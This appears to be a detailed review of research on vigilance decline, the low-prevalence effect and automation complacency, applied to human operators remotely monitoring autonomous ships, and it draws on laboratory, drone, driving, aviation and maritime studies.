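Part of the dispute over underload and overload comes from using "demand" to mean both how often people must respond and how often they must make a judgement. In Grier and colleagues' experiment, the students who did the traditional task had to press a key only once a minute on average, which sounds like underload. But they had to judge every part, and each was on the screen for a fifth of a second, so they could hardly look away.

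A remote operator has far fewer judgements to make than the students did. On the MUNIN round she would view 54 panels an hour (six dashboards of nine panels each), whereas the students inspected 1,200 parts an hour. Their high workload ratings are therefore a poor guide to hers. If she finds the shift tiring, it is more likely because the screens provide too little stimulation to hold her attention and she has to work hard to keep it on them.

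That explains how a task can be both boring and tiring, but it does not settle whether effort uses up a resource or people become less willing to make an effort. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one attempt to combine the two ideas, but consider the evidence for it too thin so far. It proposes that brain cells hold a reserve of fuel that people draw on only when a task seems worth it.

If both too little and too much demand impair performance, a moderate amount might be best. In one study that Hemmerich and colleagues cite, performance declined markedly under low and high mental load but not under an intermediate load. Other studies have not always reproduced this result, and nobody has established what an intermediate load would be for someone monitoring six ships.

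### Passive fatigue

Fatigue researchers similarly distinguish passive fatigue from active fatigue, which comes from continually adjusting what one is doing. According to *Understanding mental fatigue and its detection*, passive fatigue reduces attention and makes people sleepy without the usual signs, such as yawning. A supervisor glancing across the control room might not notice it.

Most of the evidence comes from automated driving. In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, researchers tested how well people in a simulated automated car detected signals. Their performance began to fall at 40 minutes, and their brain activity changed at about the same time. Monotonous surroundings lowered their mental workload further. Chong and Baldwin describe another simulator study in which people monitoring an automated car had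 steadily narrowing pupils and reported more mind wandering by the end. The participants also tended to respond more slowly to sounds.

Chong and Baldwin trace passive fatigue to the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem region that regulates arousal and receives information about the drawbacks and benefits of the current task. When the task no longer seems worthwhile, the region's background activity moves away from the moderate level that keeps attention focused, and people become easier to distract. This would link falling arousal to the opportunity-cost model, because boredom would come before low arousal. But Chong and Baldwin associate low arousal with weak background activity in one passage and strong activity in another. The mechanism will be difficult to test until researchers resolve this inconsistency.

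The driving results apply better to a remote operator than the laboratory results do, because the drivers were supervising a machine that was working properly. Unlike the drivers, though, the operator has no moving road to look at and no obvious personal interest in avoiding a crash, and her shift is several times longer than these drives.

### Is there a limit that training cannot remove?

Sharpe and colleagues doubt that a well-trained and motivated operator could keep watching effectively, though most of these theories leave that possibility open. They argue that biology may limit how long people can sustain attention, and that better training and stronger motivation can help people make the most of their capacity but not raise the limit much.

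Sharpe and colleagues cite evidence that people's ability to perceive signals rises and falls periodically even when they are trying to concentrate, and that some of these fluctuations are outside their control. They also note that differences between people in sustained attention are fairly stable. In a study of 10,000 people, sustained attention peaked in young adulthood, but even the best performers declined during the task. The performance of experienced meditators, who deliberately train their attention, also fluctuates and eventually declines. Sharpe and colleagues accept that motivation has a modest effect. They suspect that stimulants delay or slow the decline without raising the level that people can sustain.

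This evidence shows that the decline is common and persistent, but not that it comes from a fixed limit. A rhythm that continues throughout a watch does not by itself explain why performance is worse at the end. The meditators may have had more control over their attention than other people and still have lost some of it, as Thomson and colleagues would expect. Some studies find no decline, which counts against the view that the limit is the same in every task. Sharpe and colleagues concede that "none of this is proven to the standard required for strong theoretical commitment", and that the choice between hard and soft limits may be too crude.

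Their practical advice depends less on the biology. They want employers to design monitoring jobs around the attention that people reliably show, instead of expecting operators to overcome the decline. A shipping company could accept this advice even if the limit turned out to be partly motivational, because it would still have no proven way to keep an operator motivated through hundreds of quiet shifts.

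### What each theory predicts

Under nearly all the theories, breaks should help somewhat, so studying breaks is a poor way to choose between them. Adding a task is more informative. Depletion theorists expect higher demands to worsen the decline, as Guidetti and colleagues explain, whereas mindlessness theorists expect a more engaging task to reduce it. A clearer display should help if checking uses up resources, but if capacity shrinks to fit the work, making the work easier could leave the operator less prepared for an emergency. Some predictions in the table come directly from the theorists, and others are inferred from the mechanisms they propose.

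| Explanation | Break | Added task | Reward | Clearer display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling arousal | Helps, especially if active | Helps if stimulating | Helps while it excites her | Little effect on the decline |
| Mindless responding | Helps by interrupting the routine | Helps if it makes the work less automatic | Helps if it makes her attend to each check | Helps only if it draws her attention back |
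| Resource depletion | Helps by restoring resources | Makes the decline worse | Little lasting effect | Helps because each check costs less |
| Loss of control over attention | Helps if control recovers | Helps if it keeps her mind on the ships; otherwise competes with them | Helps while staying on task seems worthwhile | Helps because checks need less attention |
| Shrinking capacity | Little effect if she returns to the same low demand | Helps by raising demand | Little direct effect | May reduce capacity further |

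## What changes when the automation almost never fails?

An operator who takes charge of six reliable ships may be prone to miss a problem from the first minute of her shift, before her vigilance has declined. She expects to find nothing, she has months of evidence that the automation works, and she had no part in the decisions it made overnight. The vigilance experiments described so far provide little evidence about this, because their participants met a signal every few minutes, while a ship operator might wait a year for one.

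### People miss more targets when targets are rare

In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues studied how the rarity of targets affects visual search, a task in which people look for a target among other items and say whether it is there. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in searches of baggage images, mammograms and road scenes.

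*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that visual search differs from most vigilance tasks because the image stays in view until the screener moves on. An operator comparing a radar picture with a chart is doing something more like visual search than a typical vigilance task.

Rarity mainly makes people want more evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which about half the displays held a target with searches in which 1% to 30% did. When targets were rare, observers' response criteria were stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller, since the smaller studies tended to report the most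 extreme results. Expertise made no detectable difference, so a master mariner's experience may not prevent this shift.

The shift was larger when people were told after every search whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn to expect nothing after being told many times in a row that nothing was there. In some tasks where people classify items without feedback, they have even become more willing to report a target when targets are rare. A remote operator isn't told whether she was right after each check, so the laboratory figures may overstate her reluctance to report. But she does get weaker feedback, because every ship that arrives safely seems to confirm that she was right to say nothing.

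People may also search for less time when they expect no target, which is a leading explanation of the low-prevalence effect. On a ship's dashboard, this would mean a quicker glance at the radar. However, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) rejects this explanation for moving displays.

Few of these experiments used targets that appeared less than 1% of the time, and a serious fault on a reliable ship may be much rarer than that. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found 27% of these very rare items and 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A general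 lack of practice can't explain the difference, because the players were finding other items regularly, but they may have been less familiar with how the rarest items looked. Similarly, an operator who deals with engine alarms every week could still be poor at spotting a slow position error.

### How much reluctance is rational?

If hardly any checks involve a real problem, a faint mismatch on the radar is much more likely to be clutter than a ship off its route. Some reluctance to report it is therefore sensible. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives how much evidence an ideal observer would demand. She should report a problem when the expected cost of staying silent is higher than the expected cost of reporting:

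P(problem | evidence) × cost of a miss > P(no problem | evidence) × cost of a needless report

Each probability depends on how common problems are and on how well the evidence fits. Bayes' rule separates the two. The result is a threshold, β, for how many times likelier the evidence must be if there is a problem than if there isn't:

β = odds against a problem × (cost of a needless report ÷ cost of a miss)

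For the two equal bell curves used earlier, the matching response criterion is c = ln β ÷ d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. The criterion rises as problems become rarer and falls as misses become more harmful.

Suppose a problem that only a person can catch occurs once in 2,000 ship-hours. An operator watching one ship for eight hours would encounter one about every 250 shifts, or roughly once a year. With six ships, she would encounter one about every 42 shifts. If she checks each ship once an hour, and a problem is visible at only one check, the odds against a problem at any check are 1,999 to 1. The table shows her best criterion at a sensitivity of 2.68, the value at the start of the watch in the earlier example.

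| Cost of a miss, compared with a needless report | Best c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.84 | 7% | 0.002% |
| 100 times as high | 1.12 | 59% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 times as high | 0.26 | 86% | 5.5% |
| 10,000 times as high | −0.60 | 97% | 23% |

At the start of her watch, the operator in that example reported 85% of mismatches and 5% of sound positions. This would be ideal if a miss were about 900 times as bad as a needless report. By the end, she had grown more reluctant to report, and her criterion would have been ideal for a ratio of about 280. The same behaviour could therefore be prudent or negligent depending on how much harm a grounding would do, which her screen does not show.

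A grounding could easily cost 10,000 times as much as a quarter of an hour of a colleague's time, which seems to favor the policy in the bottom row. But over 48 hourly checks in a shift, that policy would produce about 11 needless reports, and colleagues would soon stop taking her reports seriously. Missing a drifting ship once is also less serious than the table implies, because its radar echo stays in the wrong place and she gets another look an hour later.

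Few operators would do this arithmetic, and people are poor at approximating it. Landy notes that observers do not set their criterion well when the odds of a signal are far from even. Airport screeners and radiologists also face the conflict in the table, since targets are rare, which favours a strict criterion, but missing one is serious, which favours a lenient one.

### Experiments on complacency

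The low-prevalence effect concerns people who are looking at the evidence, but automation complacency can stop them from looking at all. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency impairs performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. For some participants the automation's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was catching far fewer of the automation's failures than the variable-reliability group.

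*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this kind with 24 adults in more detail. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges moved away from its normal position. The automation usually corrected it. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to press a key. The automation corrected 14 of the 16 malfunctions at high reliability and nine at low reliability.

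The group with variable automation was soon detecting more than 80% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while detection stayed low in the constant group. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a catastrophic failure. The constant group improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the variable group, although both groups had detected malfunctions well when monitoring by hand.

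Even the more reliable automation in this experiment failed twice every ten minutes, so the participants were often reminded that it was imperfect, while a remote operator may go months without such a reminder. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could also limit performance after a total failure when reliability is between 99% and 100%, but they did not test automation that reliable.

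The effect depended on the 1993 participants having other work. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. An operator with six ships has to divide her attention among the ships, their voyage plans and messages from crews, so the single-task result might reassure only someone on a quiet shift with nothing to do except monitor. Half-hour sessions also can't show what a person would do after a year without a failure.

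### Is checking less a mistake?

Checking a reliable system less often can be a sensible use of time, so a low rate of checking doesn't show that operators check too little unless someone has worked out how often they should check. In the 1992 experiment, participants who neglected the gauges were also partly following instructions. The researchers had told them to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks, though they had also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable.

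Two results suggest that the constant group did not allocate its attention well. The variable group caught many more failures without doing measurably worse at the other two tasks, so closer checking seems to have interfered little with them. And within the constant group, people whose automation missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes performed no better than those whose automation missed two, although anyone adjusting their checks to the risk should have watched the less reliable system more closely. These comparisons involved few people, however, and small differences could have gone unnoticed.

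The participants also had a poor chance of discovering their mistake. If nobody responded to a malfunction, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so the system would have seemed to need no help to someone who had stopped checking it. The same could happen on a ship. If a position error disappears before the ship reaches shallow water, the operator who missed it will remember the shift as uneventful and have one more apparent reason to trust the automation.

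On the illustrative ship, the right amount of checking depends heavily on the failure rate. Suppose ten minutes of the operator's time costs $10 and she catches 85% of problems. With one problem in 2,000 ship-hours, an hourly ten-minute check pays for itself if a missed problem costs more than about $24,000. A grounding would probably cost far more. With one problem in 200,000 ship-hours, the break-even point rises to about $2.4 million, and she might do better to check less often.

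An operator cannot tell from her own experience whether her ship has a problem once every 2,000 hours on average or is a hundred times safer. At the higher rate, about 37% of operators watching a single ship would see no problems in 250 shifts, and their records would look the same as those from the safer ship. The company can estimate the rate better by combining records from many ships, but only if it also finds the problems that everyone missed.

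### Losing track of the system

An operator who checks every ship can still be unprepared to take over one. Endsley and Kiris (1995) defined the out-of-the-loop problem as losing one or more levels of situation awareness. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) explain in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that these levels are perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In the drifting-ship case, the operator could fail to see that the radar echo is out of place, to realise that the satellite position is wrong rather than the radar, or to work out that the ship will reach the shoal in two hours.

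Gouraud and colleagues describe an aviation accident that began with a failure of perception. The crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was concentrating on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft descended slowly and crashed in clear weather. Another crash, at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, involved a failure of understanding. The pilots selected the wrong units for their descent, and the aircraft descended much more steeply than they intended. The selection button showed which unit was active, but the main display did not. A remote operator whose screens show only the most critical information could face a similar difficulty.

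Wickens and Kessel found that people who had been removed from control of a system reacted more slowly and less accurately. In a study by Endsley and Rodgers, air traffic controllers who passively monitored recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft. Willems and Truitt found that passive controllers were also slower to answer questions about the traffic. These studies suggest that people keep track of a situation better when they make the decisions than when they watch someone or something else make them. That would be a problem for the operator even if she were wide awake and distrusted the automation.

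### Mind wandering

The attention that automation frees does not necessarily go to planning or better supervision. Casner and Schooler tested pilots in a simulator during the approach before landing and asked them at set moments what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds wandered more when the automation was doing most of the flying and they had no part in it. They could have thought about the next stage of the flight, but their thoughts tended to drift to other things. Gouraud and colleagues report that people in various studies spent between 24% and 60% of their time with their minds wandering, so some wandering is normal even without automation.

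A brief lapse in attention could leave an operator out of the loop long afterward. Gouraud and colleagues describe one account in which a person whose mind wanders takes in less and so understands the situation less well. The display then makes less sense to her and holds her attention less well, so her mind wanders further. For example, an operator who missed a course change at two o'clock might find the ship's track harder to interpret at three o'clock and pass over it.

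It is less clear that reliability itself causes mind wandering. Gouraud and colleagues proposed in their 2017 review that complacent operators shift their attention from monitoring to other thoughts, but allowed that mind wandering might instead cause complacency. Their 2018 study then found that mind wandering did not depend on the automation's reliability, but did affect engagement with the task. If that is right, having nothing to do may matter more than trusting the system, and teaching operators to distrust it would not stop their minds from wandering.

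### Waiting compared with time on task

On a long quiet watch, both the hours an operator has worked and the time since she last had to act could slow her down. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate these two effects. Twelve volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes, with a short break halfway. Whenever the autopilot made a large change to the altitude, speed, heading or flaps, they had to judge whether it was in the same direction as the previous large change. The wait between these changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. The researchers chose the mix of waits so that participants could not infer from a long wait alone that a change was due.

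Participants responded more slowly after longer waits, with a difference of about a quarter of a second between the shortest and the longest. They did not slow down as the session went on. Their judgements were right about 90% of the time, regardless of the wait or the time on task.

Cameras recorded participants' eyes during the seconds before each change. After a long wait, participants moved their eyes less and looked at each spot for longer, which Ficarella and colleagues interpret as disengagement. As the session went on, participants blinked more often and for longer, and looked at each spot more briefly, which the researchers interpret as falling vigilance. They also tried to predict from the eye recordings whether a response would be fast or slow. Their best predictions were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

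The experiment suggests that a slow response is not always a sign of a long watch. A fresh operator who has had nothing to do for a while could be slower than a busy one near the end of her shift. But the researchers inferred disengagement from the length of the wait and did not ask participants what they were thinking about. They also excluded changes to which participants gave no response, which would include misses. And a minute and a half is a very short wait in remote monitoring, so the quarter of a second can't be used to predict how long an operator would take to respond after three uneventful weeks.

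### Fading skill

Reliable automation also deprives operators of practice. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the routine work and leave people to deal with whatever the automation can't handle. Those situations are often the hardest and call for more skill than the routine work did. But operators kept up their skill by doing that routine work, so even an experienced operator may lose it after years of monitoring.

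Losing a skill differs from being out of the loop. An operator who has lost track of one ship can recover if she has time to study the screens, but extra time will help her less if she has lost the skill of judging a ship's position from radar and depth soundings. She may also not know she has lost it, because a quiet watch never tests it.

In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and found the same concern. When automation works well, people can come to rely on it and lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity, and they may then struggle to respond when it fails. The review was meant to guide office automation and does not establish how quickly skills fade, which a shipping company would need to know to decide how often its operators should practise.

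In the illustrative case, an operator watching one ship would use these skills on a real problem about once a year. Watching six ships would give her more practice, with about one problem every eight weeks of full-time work, but less time to look at each ship. The first generation of remote operators can draw on years at sea, as the master mariners at the Singapore centre do. If later operators begin their careers ashore, they will lack that experience, and the companies will have to find another way for them to learn these skills.

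## Does the decline appear in real work lasting hours?

The people who watched Mackworth's clock had nothing else to do, which is unusual in a job. In 1987 Mackie objected that workers seldom get to sit and stare for long, because other duties interrupt them. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) cite supporting studies, in which lifeguards and prison guards often stopped scanning to deal with someone who was breaking the rules. In 2013 Hancock blamed the decline on the design of laboratory displays, which bore people and give them no control over what happens.

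Two short drone simulations support Hancock. Gunn and colleagues found that people detected fewer threat warnings as a mission of about half an hour went on. When Parsons and colleagues let people click the mouse to destroy each threat they detected, the decline disappeared. But remote operators have that kind of control mainly when something goes wrong. On a quiet shift they also have few of the interruptions that Mackie described, so their work may be closer to the laboratory task than most jobs are. Longer and more realistic studies are a better guide to whether their performance would decline.

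### Four hours supervising simulated drones

Military drone crews can work shifts of up to 12 hours and spend most of that time watching and waiting, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*. MIT researchers simulated four hours of such work. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) describes the simulation in full.

Each participant supervised four uncrewed vehicles that searched a map for targets. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map. Automation steered them and drew up their schedules. The participant chose areas to search, labelled any targets the vehicles found and approved attacks on hostile ones. There were only four targets, and a new one became available each hour. The system prompted participants to review its schedule every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group.

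Thirty-nine people took part, three to a room, and the researchers obtained complete data from 30 of them. Participants had snacks, magazines, their phones and a spare screen with internet access, and they could talk to each other. Cameras filmed them throughout.

The required work took up 1.9% of the session on average, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. Yet participants were busy for 11.4% of the session, because they reviewed schedules and ordered searches that nobody had asked for. The total time they were busy was about the same in all three groups, even though the ten-minute group had more required work. A standard vigilance task doesn't let people with too little to do make extra work for themselves in this way.

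People who were more active found targets sooner but answered questions about the mission less accurately. Their vehicles also tracked targets for less of the time, which Hart attributes to interference with the automation's schedules.

Hart estimated from the video that participants gave the simulation their full attention for 34% of the session. They watched it while doing something else, such as eating or stretching, for another 22%, and ignored it for the remaining 44%. Full attention fell during the first three hours and then levelled off.

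So attention did decline, over hours instead of minutes. But the cameras recorded only what people appeared to be doing, so someone who stared at the screen while thinking about something else would have counted as fully attentive, even if they missed what it showed.

Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) report in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* that responses to system-generated events generally became quicker over the four hours. Practice is a likely reason, and it could have hidden some loss of alertness. The events included a blinking button and chat messages, so they resembled handovers. The result is mildly reassuring about alarms late in a shift.

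The study provides much less evidence about whether people would notice a ship drifting off its route without an alarm. Only one new target appeared each hour, so the researchers could record at most one new detection per person per hour. Finding a target also depended on where the vehicles had searched, so a late detection did not necessarily mean that the participant had stopped watching.

### How the best performers coped

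The top scorer gave the simulation her full attention for 75% of the session and ignored it for 12%. The runner-up spent about two hours arguing about politics with another participant. He had his back to the screen for much of that time but turned to check it about 42 times an hour. By Hart's figures, he was distracted for 37% of the session. Mastracchio and colleagues put it at almost a third and report that his score was 1% below the top scorer's.

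Those glances were enough because a target he missed at one would usually still be there at the next. The same is true of the drifting ship's misplaced radar echo. An operator who looked up from a book every few minutes might find it sooner than one who kept to the hourly MUNIN round, though she would have to compare the radar with the chart each time, which takes longer than a glance.

One participant who talked and still performed well is not much evidence. The top eight performers, whom Hart identified after the session, used very different strategies. One ignored the simulation 70% of the time. As a group, they were distracted for 41% of the session, only slightly less than the 44% for all participants. The woman on the other side of the political argument looked away from it whenever her opponent did, but she turned to a project on her laptop instead of her vehicles, and she was not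 among the top eight.

Across all participants, those who paid more attention tended to score higher, but the relationship was loose (a rank correlation of 0.37, just short of statistical significance). Hart also compared the scores with those from a much busier ten-minute version of the task, and found both the best and the worst results in the quiet version. More than a third of participants in the quiet version destroyed every hostile target, while five destroyed none.

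Distraction also varies between groups. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues report in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* that nine MIT students were distracted only about 12% of the time in a later experiment with the same simulation. A shipping company therefore shouldn't assume that its operators will be distracted for 44% of a shift, but they may not do much better, because they will face the same quiet screens for years.

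### A late decline over two hours

Another simulation came closer to measuring detection. For two hours, 131 students each supervised four drones, with software advising them on two main tasks. The harder task was to check whether the software had correctly marked the enemy tanks in a photograph, given that friendly tanks looked much the same. The easier task was to count green diamonds among other shapes. The software's advice was right 87% of the time for about half of the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

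On the tank task, students with the poorer advice kept up their accuracy for the first 45 minutes, but over the next hour it fell to a low of about two standard deviations below its starting level. The accuracy of students with the better advice was uneven at first and later fell by about one standard deviation at worst. On the diamond task, accuracy was mostly close to its starting level in the second hour.

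This decline came later than in laboratory tasks, where Teichner found that most declines were complete within 35 minutes. It also occurred in work that students did not find especially hard. They rated their workload at 32 to 40 out of 100, on the same scale that Grier's inspectors had marked near the top. Their sense of engagement fell by 1.3 standard deviations, while their distress did not change reliably. That pattern looks more like passive fatigue than the strain of an intense laboratory task.

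In the last quarter-hour, accuracy on the tank task returned to its starting level in both groups. The students could see their drones nearing the end of their routes and may have made a final effort. A remote operator can also see when her shift is about to end, so an alertness test ten minutes before her relief arrives might overstate how alert she was during the previous two hours.

The timing of the decline is less certain than the decline itself, because each quarter-hour contained only seven to nine images of each kind. On the diamond task, both groups did badly in the second and fourth quarter-hours and better in the third, which suggests that some batches of images were harder.

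The students also relied less on the software's advice about tanks as time went on, even when the advice was good. The software's errors may explain why they didn't rely on it more as they tired, since even the better software gave about eight wrong answers on each task in two hours. An operator whose ships almost never fail may well rely on the automation more as she tires.

### Airline pilots and altitude calls

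Experienced professionals might hold their attention better than students. Casner and Schooler tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a full-motion simulator. Each pilot monitored the flight while a colleague flew, and the researchers recorded whether the monitoring pilot made the routine spoken altitude calls.

The pilots missed 35 of 142 calls, or 25%, and only one pilot made them all. Their performance did not decline significantly between the first and third calls of a flight segment. This is weak evidence against a decline because the segments lasted only 16.5 minutes on average. There were also only about 47 calls at each stage, so a drop of 15 percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

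Interruptions had a much larger effect. Pilots made 82% of calls when they were free to monitor but only 42% (11 of 26) when they were talking or operating the aircraft's systems. The interruptions Mackie had in mind may protect people from a gradual decline, but they also cause misses. If an operator is monitoring six ships, a long conversation with the crew of one could put the other five at greater risk than the sixth hour of her watch would.

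When nothing interrupted the pilots, they reported thoughts unrelated to the flight on 36% of the occasions when the experimenter asked. Many saved their daydreaming for gaps between altitude assignments. During arrivals, when one assigned altitude followed another without a break, they daydreamed anyway and missed calls. Casner and Schooler conclude that watching continuously, accepting interruptions and letting one's thoughts drift all lead to misses, in different ways.

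The 25% miss rate may not carry over to ship operators, though, because an altitude call is not a typical vigilance signal. The pilot knows that the call is coming and has to remember to make it at the right moment, whereas an operator looking for a position error does not know whether there is one to find.

### Watching an automated car

Experiments on automated driving show a more familiar decline. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had 22 people monitor the road in a simulator for 40 minutes, watching for hazards that the automation might miss. By the end, they were detecting 30% fewer hazards than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), DeLucia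 says a second study by the team also suggests that people find it hard to keep monitoring an automated car effectively.

A 30% fall would matter on a ship. An operator who began her watch catching 85 of every 100 mismatches would, after the same proportional fall, catch about 60. But hazards in the simulator came every few minutes. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, cite an analysis of real-road driving in which a partially automated vehicle needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour.

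The wider driving literature does not show whether the decline appears over hours of real work. McWilliams and Ward reviewed 20 papers on driver vigilance in partially automated cars, with samples of 10 to 184 people. None of the drives lasted more than an hour, and only two of the studies took place on real roads, with 22 and 10 drivers.

Nine of the 20 papers tested each driver with only one emergency, so their results can't show how a driver's detection changes during a drive. They can still show whether people react more slowly after automated driving than after manual driving, or after 30 minutes than after 10. The drivers' own reports are more consistent. In several studies, drivers reported feeling less engaged after automated driving than before it. In one of these, with 184 participants, engagement fell more during automated driving than during manual driving.

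McWilliams and Ward also left out studies in which people did other things while driving. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of underload, but it excludes the phones, snacks and conversation that took up so much of the MIT session. People who supervise real automation, in cars or from shore, are likely to find something else to do.

### Two ships aground

Accidents at sea show what can happen over a longer period. In June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 miles off its route from Bermuda to Boston. The cable to its satellite antenna had come loose about an hour after departure, more than a day earlier. The receiver then estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, without allowing for wind and current, and the autopilot followed those estimates. US investigators blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation,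 along with poor training and equipment design.

This is close to the hypothetical case of the drifting ship. The display marked the change with a few small letters, and the officers had other ways to check their position, including radar and a separate radio navigation system. A decline in vigilance during a watch cannot be the main explanation, because a fresh officer took over several times while the error was growing, and each one missed it even at the start of his four-hour watch. Automation complacency fits these facts better, since the satellite receiver had been reliable and nobody properly compared it with anything else.

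The 2018 grounding of the cargo ship Priscilla in the Pentland Firth, off Scotland, is harder to interpret. Drawing on the British investigators' report, Chan, Pazouki and Norman, in *An Analytical Assessment of the Situational Awareness of Seafarers*, attribute the grounding partly to automation complacency. They also list fatigue, boredom and a failure to use the bridge's navigational aids. All of these may have contributed, but there is no way to tell from a single accident whether a rested officer would have stayed on course.

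Reports like these show that trained officers can overlook a visible problem for hours in real work, which a 40-minute experiment cannot do. They can also show how it happened, such as through a warning too small to notice or a check the crew skipped. But investigators know how the voyage ended, which can make an ordinary watch look careless. They can pick out the one reading that should have alarmed the officer, who saw it among hundreds of others that meant nothing.

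Accident reports also leave out the watches on which nothing went wrong, so they cannot show whether boredom raises the risk of an accident. Suppose investigators found that the officer had been bored in eight out of ten groundings. If officers were also bored on eight out of ten uneventful watches, a bored watch would be no more likely than any other to end in a grounding. If they were bored on only two out of ten, it would be 16 times as likely.

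The same problem applies to time on watch. A cluster of groundings in the fourth hour would be weak evidence of a decline unless we also knew how often ships are near rocks in that hour and how many errors officers catch then. Ships' bridges rarely keep such records, but a remote operations centre could, because its software can log which dashboards an operator opens and when, on watches with and without accidents.

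## What have studies of ship operators found?

A few researchers have studied remote ship operators directly, usually in a simulator and with a small number of people. Studies of drones, cars and crewed ships provide only indirect evidence about the job.

### Five minutes of monitoring or thirty

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments. Thirty-two people supervised a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, a small autonomous ferry that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology designed to carry passengers across a canal in Trondheim. Half were licensed navigators and half regularly played video games. They monitored for either 5 or 30 minutes before something went wrong. Each person dealt with a handover and then a takeover.

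*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) describes the emergency in more detail. The ferry shuttled across the canal by itself until a boat came within 40 metres. It then slowed to a stop to let the boat pass, as its designers intended, but this left it in the path of a second boat. The participant had 20 or 60 seconds to take control before the second boat hit the ferry. Some participants supervised one ferry in light traffic and others three in heavy traffic. A warning appeared on the screen in only some tests.

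Veitch and colleagues report that monitoring time affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Participants did worse when they had three ferries to monitor, little time to take over, or no decision support. Cheng and colleagues analysed the same experiment and found that everyone who had 60 seconds took over in time, while nobody did who had 20 seconds, three ferries and no warning.

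Monitoring time had no statistically significant effect on how quickly people took over (p = 0.16). If monitoring time made no difference, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. An important effect is still possible, because if 16 people monitored for each length of time, a simple comparison would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it were about one standard deviation or more, which is very large. A shipping company also can't work out from the published p-values how many seconds the longer monitoring period might have added to the takeover.

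Cheng and colleagues did find statistically significant effects of monitoring time on three other measures: how far away the other boats were at the moment of takeover, whether the participant had a plan for avoiding them, and how close they came afterwards. They infer that long monitoring dulls operators' perception, but the results for the last measure don't clearly support this. Among people who had 20 seconds and took over before a collision, half of those who had monitored for 30 minutes then kept both boats at a safe distance, compared with none of those who had monitored for 5 minutes. With 60 seconds, the shares were a third after 30 minutes of monitoring and a quarter after 5. Longer monitoring therefore went with slightly better steering, although the 60-second figures appear to come from groups of only about six and eight tests.

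The conclusions also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version with the same title (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2023), monitoring time affected performance in combination with time pressure, and gamers had an advantage in some conditions. In the 2024 version, neither group outperformed the other. The name for monitoring time, which was either 5 or 30 minutes, changed too. The 2023 version called it "vigilance", Cheng and colleagues called it "boredom", and the final paper called it "monitoring time". Only the final term describes what the researchers varied. The term "vigilance" might lead readers to think that they had tested the effect of vigilance on performance rather than the effect of waiting.

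The experiment provides even less evidence about detection. The researchers required participants to keep watching the screens and excluded failure to watch from their analysis, although a company would most want to know about this failure. They interviewed participants to find out whether they had noticed the danger in advance. None of the five factors significantly affected the answers, but people may not remember accurately when they noticed a boat, especially after a collision.

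### Can half an hour stand for a shift?

Cheng and colleagues chose 5 and 30 minutes because earlier research suggested that people stay vigilant for the first 5 minutes and probably lose vigilance after 20 to 30. Most of the decline seen in laboratories comes in the first half-hour, so these times are a sensible choice for studying it. If supervising a ferry produced the same early decline, most of it should have occurred by the time the second boat appeared.

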